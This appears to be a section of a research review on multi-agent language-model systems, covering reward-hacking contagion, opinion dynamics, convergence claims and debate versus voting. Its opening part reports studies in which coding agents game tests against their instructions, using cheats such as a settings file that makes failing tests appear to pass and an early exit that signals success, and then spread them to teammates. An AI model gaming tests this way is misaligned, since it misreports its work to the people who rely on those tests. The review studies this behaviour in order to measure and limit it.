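Misbehaviour can also spread between agents that don't need to agree on anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong result, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that targeted them, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test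 pass anyway.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. The cheating rate, which corresponds to a slip rate, can thus depend heavily on the wording of the task.

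Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat, which could explain part of this difference. Vaid therefore also planted varying numbers of cheats in the record, with 78 agents per entry.

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
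| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheating teammate has by far the largest effect, so one is enough to get many of these agents to cheat. Whether cheating dies out would then depend on how fast they return to honest work.

Detecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. An agent that sees a cheat learns how to pass the test, however the cheat is labelled. Warnings worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat was unlabelled.

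The effect lasted within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so replacing agents could be an effective way to recover.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest, which left 191 live agents. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Overall, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others cheated 2% of the time.

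Most of the initial 11% must have started cheating without seeing the planted cheater's work, because at most six of the 191 live agents (3%) had it as a neighbour. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail led them to cheat. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Honest neighbours can therefore also cause errors, which the models of truthful and false agents do not allow for. On the second problem, nobody cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, so the spread depended on the task as well as the network. The 2% figure apparently includes that second problem, which would explain why it is so much lower than the initial rate on the first.

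Models also differed greatly. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern with other models and two other cheats. They trained small models until they learned to cheat, then showed the resulting code to 14 other models as examples from a teammate. One cheat adds a settings file that makes failing tests appear to pass, and the other ends the test program early with a signal of success. The table shows how often agents cheated after seeing ten examples.

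| Model | Settings file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A contagion rate measured for one model and one kind of cheat is therefore weak evidence about the rate for other models or cheats. Hu and colleagues suggest that the settings file spreads more easily because it looks like an ordinary part of a test set-up.

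Hu and colleagues also studied chains in which each agent learns only from the code of the agent before it. Suppose an agent sees k earlier submissions, a small fraction x of which contain a cheat. It sees a cheat with probability about kx. If it then cheats with probability θ, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u, the fraction of cheats among passing submissions is multiplied by about kθ/u at each step. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, this factor is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, but 1.67 if they solve only 30%. Cheating should therefore spread more easily on hard tasks, where there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. In the experiments, cheats usually became rarer along chains that used all tasks, but persisted in several chains that used only hard ones. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early-exit cheat became more common after the original cheater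 had left, and the justifications for it became more persuasive.

Contagion is harder to distinguish from a shared tendency to cheat outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seemed to spread through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion.

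### What the designs can show

No faulty agent in these experiments told different listeners different things in the same round, so the experiments did not test the kind of liar that makes the bound N ≥ 3B + 1 necessary.

The experiments also measure success differently. The number games have no correct answer, so they test whether a group can coordinate but not whether it can find the truth. Accuracy and attack success rates do not distinguish honest agents that agreed on one wrong answer from those that split among several. The number games used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the frontier models were tested on other tasks, so these experiments do not show whether larger models would stall in the same way.

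Vaid's planted records come closest to measuring a contagion rate, because agents in different conditions differ only in what they see. The 44% cheating rate among agents with a cheating neighbour may include agents that were already cheating, so it is not the rate at which honest agents start cheating. Measuring recovery would require following agents after they start to cheat, and the runs were short. Without both the contagion and recovery rates, nobody can calculate where the share of cheaters would have settled. It had reached 30% and was still rising when the network experiment ended.

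## Whether language models update as the theory assumes

Under repeated averaging, disagreement in a connected group without stubborn agents should shrink at a rate that depends on the network, and the group should settle on a weighted average of its starting opinions. In tests on language models, the prediction about how disagreement shrinks has held up much better than the prediction about the final opinion.

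### Speed and destination

Yazici and colleagues ran groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds on contested topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent's instructions told it whether to start for, neutral or against, and how much weight to give its own previous opinion (60% or 80% in the main runs). The rest went equally to its neighbours. The researchers could therefore calculate the averaging forecast from the intended weights, without fitting anything. They put the messages' sentiment scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

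In 50 runs about Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 along a nearly exponential curve. Theory ties the speed to λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which was 1/2 in the three-agent example. Disagreement should halve every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, which is 3.1 rounds for λ₂ = 0.8 and 13.5 for λ₂ = 0.95. The measured halving times followed this curve closely.

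The forecast of the final opinion had a root mean squared error of 0.32, about a third of the scale. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was in the right category 32% of the time, no better than guessing. They also started some groups with large majorities on one side. Groups that began against Bitcoin stayed against it, but groups that began in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the agents leaned toward approval.

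A weak pull toward one fixed opinion could produce this combination. Suppose λ₂ is 0.9 and every agent also moves 3% of the way toward the same fixed opinion in each round. Disagreement then halves in 5.1 rounds instead of 6.6, but after 80 rounds the starting opinions have only 9% (0.97⁸⁰) of their original influence on the outcome.

### How well Friedkin–Johnsen fits

Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen parameters to ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions by minimising the mean squared error between the predicted and reported probabilities. They used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimisation method that keeps each parameter within set limits. In a harder test, they fitted the model to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10. The table gives the results for common-sense questions. R² is the share of the variation in the probabilities that the model accounts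 for, and the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Model | Typical error, all rounds | R², all rounds | Typical error, rounds 8–10 predicted | R², rounds 8–10 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 | 0.981 | 6.0 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.4 | 0.973 | 5.0 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.0 | 0.972 | 7.0 | 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.6 | 0.956 | 8.3 | 0.927 |
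| MiniMax M2.5 | 8.4 | 0.927 | 11.8 | 0.857 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 13.4 | 0.853 | 17.3 | 0.772 |

These fits are close, but a high R² is easy to get here. Suppose an agent raises its probability for one option from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the other four from 0.025 to 0.0125. A forecast of no change would still have an R² above 0.99, because most of the variation is between the favoured option and the other four. Most groups had settled before round 10, so there was little change left to predict in the last three rounds.

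The instructions also helped the mathematical model fit. They told highly agreeable agents to shift their belief by 70–80% whenever a peer gave any reason, and moderately agreeable ones to shift it by 30–40% if a peer exposed a real flaw. The experiment therefore partly tests whether language models follow instructions to update roughly as the equations do. The same concern applies to *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), which found a close fit for DeepSeek V3 and a poor one for Mistral Large. In its Friedkin–Johnsen condition, the instructions drew agents' attention to their initial beliefs.

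In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) set a stricter test by fitting the changes in opinion between rounds instead of the opinions themselves. Three agents in a ring diagnosed a disease from its symptoms and revised their answers five times. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 30–37% of the variation in these changes in the runs used for fitting, but only 4–12% in runs not used for fitting. Pokharel and Dantu then replaced each agent's starting opinion in the model with a hidden anchor, an unstated opinion estimated from the data. In the runs not used for fitting, this raised the figure to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B, made no real difference for Qwen3-32B, and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

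Llama's opinions also moved outside the range of the group's starting opinions, which cannot happen in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In 77% of its runs, some agent's probability for the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in the group. This happened in about a quarter of the runs with the other two models. However, the Llama groups were not better at diagnosis. They ended with the correct disease ranked first in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

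### Measuring one update at a time

Dhayalkar measured the update rule without assuming its form. The software edited the conversation record so that the model appeared to have already stated its confidence in a claim, say 20%. It then reported another participant's estimate and asked the model for its updated confidence. The experiment combined seven starting opinions between 5% and 95% with seven peer opinions, four wordings and 45 claims (15 true, 15 false and 15 uncertain), for 8,820 exchanges per model. In another 315 exchanges per model, the model had to reconsider without hearing from anyone. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters were tested, for a total of 73,080 exchanges.

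The realised weight expresses each response as the weight that an averaging agent would have given its peer:

realised weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (peer's opinion − old opinion).

For example, an agent at 0.20 hears a peer at 0.80:

| New opinion | Realised weight | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | Moved halfway to the peer |
| 0.20 | 0 | Ignored the peer |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | Moved past the peer |
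| 0.11 | −0.15 | Moved away from the peer |

Averaging allows only weights from 0 to 1. Bounded confidence has the same limit because it changes only which opinions an agent averages.

All eight models often broke this limit. In the next table, drift is the average change in the mean opinion of two agents that hear each other. For instance, if agents at 0.20 and 0.80 move to 0.50 and 0.70, their mean rises from 0.50 to 0.60, a drift of 0.10. If the two agents gave each other equal weight, the drift would be zero.

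| Model | Updates outside the range of the two opinions | Outside the range and against the model's own drift | Updates away from the peer | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
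| Gemma-3-4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 |

The third column leaves out updates in the direction the model would have moved anyway when asked to reconsider. Its figures are much lower, so most updates outside the range seem to reflect the model's own view of the claim more than a reaction to the peer. In a seventh of the exchanges, the peer repeats the agent's own number, so the range is a single point and almost any change falls outside it.

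Dhayalkar interprets negative weights as active repulsion, but a hidden opinion can also produce them. Suppose a model's own view is 0.05, the software attributes an opinion of 0.20 to it, and its peer's opinion is 0.80. If the model gives its own view 80% of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two numbers, it moves to 0.14. This is further from the peer than the attributed 0.20, so the realised weight on the peer is −0.1, although all three weights the model used are positive. Negative weights therefore rule out plain averaging of the two visible opinions, but not averaging that includes a hidden one.

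Departures from averaging can also help a group. Llama-3.1-8B drifted toward agreeing with true claims and disagreeing with false ones, so its own knowledge moved the discussion toward the truth. The two smallest models drifted toward agreement by about the same amount on both, which suggests that they tend to agree with any claim.

### Why accurate steps can lead to the wrong place

Suppose a group's average opinion starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.01 per round. A model of averaging with equal weights predicts that it stays at 0.50. The prediction is off by 0.01 after one round and by 0.30 after 30 rounds.

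A test of single steps would hardly detect the drift. If individual updates also vary randomly by about 0.05 around their expected value, the typical one-step error is 0.051 for a rule that ignores the drift and 0.050 for one that includes it. After 30 rounds, however, the drift has moved the group's average by 0.30, while the random variation has typically moved it by only 0.08 in a group of 12 agents and 0.003 in a group of 10,000.

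Attachment to a starting opinion limits the damage. If every agent gives 10% of its weight to its starting opinion, the drift stops at 0.01/0.1 = 0.10 above the start, where the pull back toward that opinion cancels the upward push. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups where software updates the agents' beliefs by formula and language models carry the messages. Small distortions in the messages built up into a confident wrong consensus among agents that only averaged, but had little effect on agents anchored to their initial opinions.

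### Groups of 12 and 10,000

Dhayalkar also ran 640 groups of twelve live agents for eight rounds. The groups used four kinds of network and discussed four of the 45 claims, two of them false: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that humans use only 10% of their brains. Dhayalkar then made two predictions from the same starting opinions and encounters. One used averaging with a weight of 0.5 on the peer's opinion. The other used a fitted rule that interpolates between the measured responses to different pairs of opinions.

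Averaging's one-step prediction errors were 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as the fitted rule's, depending on the model. The gap between the highest and lowest opinion, which cannot grow under averaging, grew in 6% to 26% of rounds. For Qwen2.5-3B, averaging approximated single steps reasonably well but mispredicted where opinions ended up. On a false claim, it predicted that belief would rise, but the live agents' belief fell.

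Running live models in larger groups would have been too expensive, so simulations of 10,000 agents used the fitted rule instead. Each agent heard one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds, and each model's rule was run 1,620 times across 27 networks. Groups based on the two smallest Qwen models reliably came to believe the false claims. Those based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B did so in 83% and 88% of runs, and groups based on the other four models rejected the claims. Size alone does not explain the difference, because groups based on the 3B Qwen model rejected the claims while those based on the 7B model usually believed them.

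The starting average, which varied from 0.3 to 0.7, had almost no effect on where the two smallest models ended. For four of the other models, a difference of 0.1 in the starting average left a difference of about 0.02 to 0.05 at the end.

The drift must depend on the claim, on the current opinions, or on both. A constant drift would carry the average to the end of the scale, but the live Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B groups finished at 0.73 and 0.79 on false claims, and both models drifted slightly downward on average over all 15 false claims. The finding that four of eight models drift into false belief comes from only two false claims, and the split might differ for other misconceptions.

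Wording also changed the outcome. In otherwise identical simulations, Qwen2.5-3B groups ended at an average of 0.45 when peers stated their numbers neutrally, 0.30 when they sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure. Confident wording lowered the final average for seven of the eight models. A longer neutral message generally had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the effect of wording. In a single exchange, some of these differences were too small to detect.

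### A pull toward the model's own opinion

Several of these results suggest that each model has its own opinion on a topic and returns to it. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested this idea with groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. They fitted rules in which an agent's next opinion is

λ_s × its current opinion + λ_n × its neighbours' average + λ_0 × its starting opinion + λ_b × b,

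where the weights sum to one and b is a single opinion shared by all the agents. Without the last term, this is a Friedkin–Johnsen model.

Adding b reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56–66% for Qwen3. It also helped for Gemma 3, except on climate change, where the simpler rules were already accurate. Adding the starting opinion made almost no difference. Its weight, λ_0, never exceeded 0.04, while the weight on b, λ_b, was between 0.17 and 0.37. At equilibrium, the starting opinions make up a share λ_0/(λ_0 + λ_b) of the outcome, at most 12% with the fitted values.

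The weight agents gave their neighbours varied widely. It was 0.4% for Llama 3.1 agents on gun control and 17% for Qwen3 agents on vaccines. For some groups, a rule that ignored neighbours predicted opinions as well as any other rule. Agents can therefore come to agree without persuading one another, because each returns to the same opinion on its own. Probine and colleagues caution that b may also reflect the instructions and the way they scored opinions.

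Much of the disagreement about the Friedkin–Johnsen model may come from how the agents got their starting opinions. Probine et al. and Yazici et al. assigned these opinions, so they often differed from what the language model would have answered by itself. In the experiments of Abedini et al., the agents first answered alone, so their starting opinions were already close to the language model's own view, and a pull toward one is hard to distinguish from a pull toward the other. Llama 3.1 70B in the diagnosis task is an exception, since its agents also answered alone first but then moved well beyond their starting opinions.

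### Committed agents and the 30-round limit

In some of the 10,000-agent simulations, Dhayalkar fixed the opinions of up to 10% of the agents at 0.95. If the other agents only averaged opinions, this minority would eventually bring everyone to 0.95. In the simulations, however, raising the minority's share to 10% changed the final average opinion by at most 0.15. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a population instead of winning it over.

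Thirty rounds may have been too few for capture. Suppose ordinary agents start at an average of 0.50 and each moves a fraction w of the way toward one random agent per round. If a share z of all agents is committed to 0.95, the expected distance between the ordinary agents' average and 0.95 is multiplied by 1 − wz each round.

| Committed agents | Average of ordinary agents after 30 rounds, w = 0.5 | Same, w = 0.1 |
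|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The time limit alone could therefore explain why a 1% minority had little effect. It is enough to explain the result for a 10% minority only if agents respond weakly to their peers.

A pull toward the model's own opinion would permanently limit the minority's influence. If the agents with w = 0.5 also move a quarter of the way toward 0.30 each round, a 10% minority raises their equilibrium only from 0.30 to 0.41. They nearly reach it within 30 rounds, so a longer run would change almost nothing. Running the same simulations for several hundred rounds would show which explanation is right, and would take little compute because they need no live models.

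The evidence for fragmentation is also weaker than it looks. With 10% committed agents, the share of runs that reached consensus, defined as a standard deviation below 0.12, fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. But if the measure includes the committed agents, a run can miss this threshold even when the ordinary agents agree perfectly. For example, if 10% of a population is at 0.95 and everyone else is at 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.135.

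These committed agents also only repeated a number, whereas the attackers in Abedini and colleagues' study argued for their answers, which may be why a single attacker could mislead most of a small group.

### Does the network matter?

Connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average of the simulated populations, so Dhayalkar concludes that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. In the live groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

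But in averaging theory, connectivity predicts how fast a group agrees, not which opinion it settles on. If 10,000 equally influential averaging agents start with random opinions with a standard deviation of 0.3, their final opinion typically differs from the starting average by only 0.003, whatever the network. Connectivity would therefore explain almost nothing about the final average even if the agents followed the theory perfectly. The design also weakened the effect of extra links, because each agent heard only one neighbour per round, however many it had.

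The studies that found a network effect measured other things. Yazici and colleagues measured how fast agents converge, which can affect the result when a discussion ends early. After eight rounds of averaging, about 17% of the initial disagreement remains if λ₂ is 0.8, and 66% if it is 0.95. Abedini and colleagues varied the position of a single attacker, which was far more successful at the hub of a star than at a leaf. The network can still determine how much harm one liar does even when it has little effect on the average opinion of interchangeable agents.

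It is unknown how far the measured update rule applies to the largest current models, whose developers often do not fully release the token probabilities that Dhayalkar's method needs. The method also reduces each belief to one number and each message to one sentence, so it cannot show how an agent responds to a good argument. Larger models do not necessarily follow the classical rules more closely. In the diagnosis task, the largest of the three models, Llama 3.1 70B, departed from those rules the most, and the rules beat the hidden-anchor model most clearly for the smallest, gpt-oss-20b.

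## What a report of convergence can establish

Reports about multi-agent AI tend to make one of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the group converges, that it converges to the truth, that it tolerates B faulty agents, or that one network design is safer than another.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

One way to show that a group converges is to prove that its equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable under the rule the agents actually follow. Without such a proof, a claim of convergence should specify a tolerance, a time and a set of starting points, as in "after 20 rounds, all honest agents were within 0.05 of each other in 96 of 100 runs from random starts". Often the only evidence is that the average stopped moving, or that the agents said they agreed.

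How often agents say they agree can have almost nothing to do with what they decide. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Depending on the committee, members expressed strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet in 92–97% of comparisons, they ended with the option they had started with.

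Showing that a group converges to the truth requires questions with known answers and a comparison with the same agents working alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer hard multiple-choice questions and revise their answers twice. When the agents read one another's reasoning, an average of 90% of them ended on the same answer, and the group's most common answer was right 61% of the time. When each agent revised alone, only 82% agreed, but the most common answer was right 67% of the time.

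Studies of failed runs alone are weaker evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents converged without checking the answer in 32.8% of 3,211 failed runs. Without knowing how often this happened in successful runs, we can't tell whether such convergence makes failure more likely.

The claim that a group tolerates B faulty agents covers everything those agents might do, so only a theorem about the group's own update rule can fully establish it. Meeting the bound N ≥ 3B + 1 is not enough. Tests can refute the claim, and they are most informative when the attacker knows the defence and can adapt to it. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one adversarial strategy, and the liars in Anand and Pappas' experiments did not know about the trimming filter. In a harder test, the liars would know how many values the filter removes and could send different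 numbers to different agents, and the experimenters would report the worst result over many strategies.

To compare the safety of two networks, researchers must use the same agents, questions and number of model calls in both, and place the faulty agent at each position in turn. Which network does better can also depend on the task. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five Qwen2.5-7B agents, none of them liars, discuss questions for two rounds. On arithmetic, the group was right 84% of the time in a sparse network and 76% when every agent heard all the others. On formal logic, it was right 48% of the time in the sparse network and 56% in the full one.

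Removing links does not necessarily make agents more independent either. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each agent hear two peers instead of nine, the rate at which agents adopted the previous round's most common answer on maths problems fell only from 73.4% to 69.4%.

### Separating the possible causes of a gap

Suppose a theorem predicts that every agent will be truthful, but on average 10% end up false, as in the April 2025 experiment. The checks in this table can distinguish the possible causes, and several may act at once.

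| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Count how often truthful agents turn false when all their neighbours are truthful | The rate is above zero |
| Contagion faster than recovery | Count how much each false neighbour raises that rate, and how soon false agents recover | A lone false agent misleads more than one other before it recovers |
| A second stable equilibrium | Start the same question from different false shares | The end state depends on the start |
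| Chance in a small group | Repeat with larger groups | The gap shrinks as groups grow |
| Unfinished change | Run several times longer | The average keeps moving |
| A mixture of outcomes | Plot the end state of every run | The runs form separate clusters |

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured something close to the rates in the first two rows. In the multiple-choice test, 12.9% of right answers turned wrong per round of debate, and 18.9% of wrong answers turned right. Because these are percentages of different groups, the net effect depends on how many agents are already right. If 60% are right, 7.7% of all agents turn wrong in a round and 7.6% turn right, so accuracy stops rising, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the exchange as constructive on balance. The 12.9% rate also combines slips with contagion.

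Rates averaged over many questions can also mislead. On the maths problems, agents changed 18.8% of wrong answers to right ones each round, and 6.9% of right answers to wrong ones. If these rates applied to every problem, about 73% of the agents would eventually be right, and a group of ten wrong agents would have an 88% chance of at least one correcting itself in a single round. But after the last round, at least one agent was right on only 64.5% of the problems. Agents must therefore have corrected themselves often on some problems and rarely on others, so an equilibrium calculated from the average rates would be wrong for most problems.

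### How little a few runs prove

Both Berdoz and colleagues and Anand and Pappas give 95% Wilson intervals for their main results. If a share p̂ of n runs succeeded, the interval contains every true success rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The more familiar margin of error uses p̂ instead of p under the root, so after ten successes in ten runs it is zero, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem.

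| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 0–13% |
| 96 of 100 | 96% | 90–98% |

In Anand and Pappas' games without liars, the success rate was 70% with 10 rounds, 80% with 20 and 90% with 30. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and the confidence intervals for 70% and 90% overlap widely, so the increase may be due to chance. Berdoz and colleagues ran each setting with liars 25 times, so a setting in which no run reached consensus could still have a true success rate as high as 13%. A system needs 73 successes in a row to raise the lower limit of the confidence interval for its success rate to 95%, and 381 to raise it to 99%.

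These intervals also assume that the runs are independent and resemble the cases of interest. Repeating five questions 20 times each gives 100 runs but reveals little about a sixth question. More runs against the same scripted liar don't show how the group would fare against a more effective one.

### Does debate lead to correct answers?

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Choi and colleagues represent each model as an urn of balls labeled with possible answers. The model gives each answer with a probability proportional to the number of balls labeled with it, then adds one matching ball for every answer it reads, including its own.

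Suppose five agents all hear one another, and each starts with two balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Each is right with probability 2/3, so on average 10/3 of the five answers are right. The expected share of balls for the right answer after one round is

(2 + 10/3) / (3 + 5) = 2/3,

the same as before. Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. The share can still change in any one debate. Five right answers would raise it to 7/8, and two would lower it to 1/2. The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. This holds for identical agents that all hear one another, but it can fail when they form a line or a ring.

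The theorem describes each agent's own accuracy, but the accuracy of the group's vote can fall. In the example, a majority vote on the first answers is right 79% of the time. After one round of debate, all five agents have the same new mixture of balls, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Voting is less effective when answers are less independent, and a majority vote is now right only 76% of the time.

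Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using seven benchmarks. Later studies gave voting about as much computation as debate by having the models produce more independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions, and *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models. The table gives average accuracy. Its debate figure for Choi and colleagues is from the best of nine versions of debate.

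| Test | One agent | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | – | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | – | 58.2% | 60.1% |

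Debate clearly beats a single answer, but most of that gain comes from having several answers. The results favouring debate are less certain than they look. Wunderlich and colleagues' test used 1,000 questions, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of almost three points, although comparing methods question by question could be more precise. Each figure is also the best of several configurations, which favours methods with more settings to vary. In Zhao and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B, removing one subject with 60 questions shrinks debate's lead from 3.2 points to 0.8.

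Software errors can also decide such close comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debate transcripts had exceeded some models' input limits without triggering a warning. Before they fixed this, debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting. Afterwards the two were about equal, though debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens.

Averages near zero can hide large effects in both directions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports many questions on which debate beat voting and many on which it lost. Zhao and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

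gain = H·R + M·I − V·L.

H is the share of questions on which some agent is right but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that debate corrects. M is the share on which no agent is right at first, and I is the fraction of these that debate gets right. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that debate gets wrong.

Suppose V is 70%, and H and M are 15% each. If debate corrects 40% of the H errors and 5% of the M errors but spoils 5% of the right votes, accuracy rises by 3.3 percentage points. If it spoils 10% of the right votes instead, accuracy falls by 0.3 points. The more accurate voting already is, the more accuracy debate loses by spoiling even a small share of right votes.

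Debate can therefore help if agents recognise a right answer that only a minority holds. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took discussions that began with both right and wrong answers and changed only the messages an agent read. Three short messages in favour of the right answer raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, but an agent that believes anything its peers write would improve too. In a more informative test, the researchers removed the stated answers from the messages and compared correct reasoning with wrong reasoning of equal length. Correct reasoning left the models more favourable to the right answer in all four combinations of model and benchmark, so the models responded at least partly to the quality of the argument. Zhao and colleagues still write that their results "do not imply that debate is generally better than voting".

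Several theorems give conditions under which debate improves expected accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves an improvement when agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents whose training makes their criticism favour the right answer. Both results assume that some signal already points toward the truth. A liar that always reports full confidence would break the first paper's assumption about confidence.

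Most of these tests give every agent the same question and no private information, which suits voting. Debate may be more useful when agents need to combine facts that different agents hold, as in the hiring task in Anthropic's experiments, because a vote can't do that. The tests also use mostly small models, partly because the strongest models already score too high on these benchmarks to improve much. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that debate between copies of a small model usually does about as well as voting with the same amount of computation, and that agreement at the end is not a reason to trust the answer.

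### The case for idealised theorems

No group of language models satisfies the theorems' assumptions exactly, and people give some theorems undeserved authority by citing them for systems that follow other rules. The theorems are still useful, partly because they identify what to measure. The claim that "errors might spread" is hard to test, but the condition R_err < 1 replaces it with rates that researchers can measure and designers can change.

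An idealised theorem can also serve as a baseline. If debate were a martingale, the agents' average accuracy would stay flat, so any rise or fall needs an explanation. Choi and colleagues used this baseline to look for improvements. When they kept each correct answer unchanged once an agent had given it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the answers, so they also had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. After two rounds, that raised the Qwen agents' average accuracy across all benchmarks from 73% to 76%, still just below plain voting.

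Approximate assumptions are often good enough if the system is far from a threshold. For example, Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy stayed roughly constant even in a ring, where their condition can fail. Closer to a threshold, small violations can have large effects, and an update rule that predicts single steps accurately can still miss a slow drift. A designer should therefore aim for an R_err well below one, such as 0.5, because with an estimate of 0.95, a modest error in the measured rates could mean the true value is above one.

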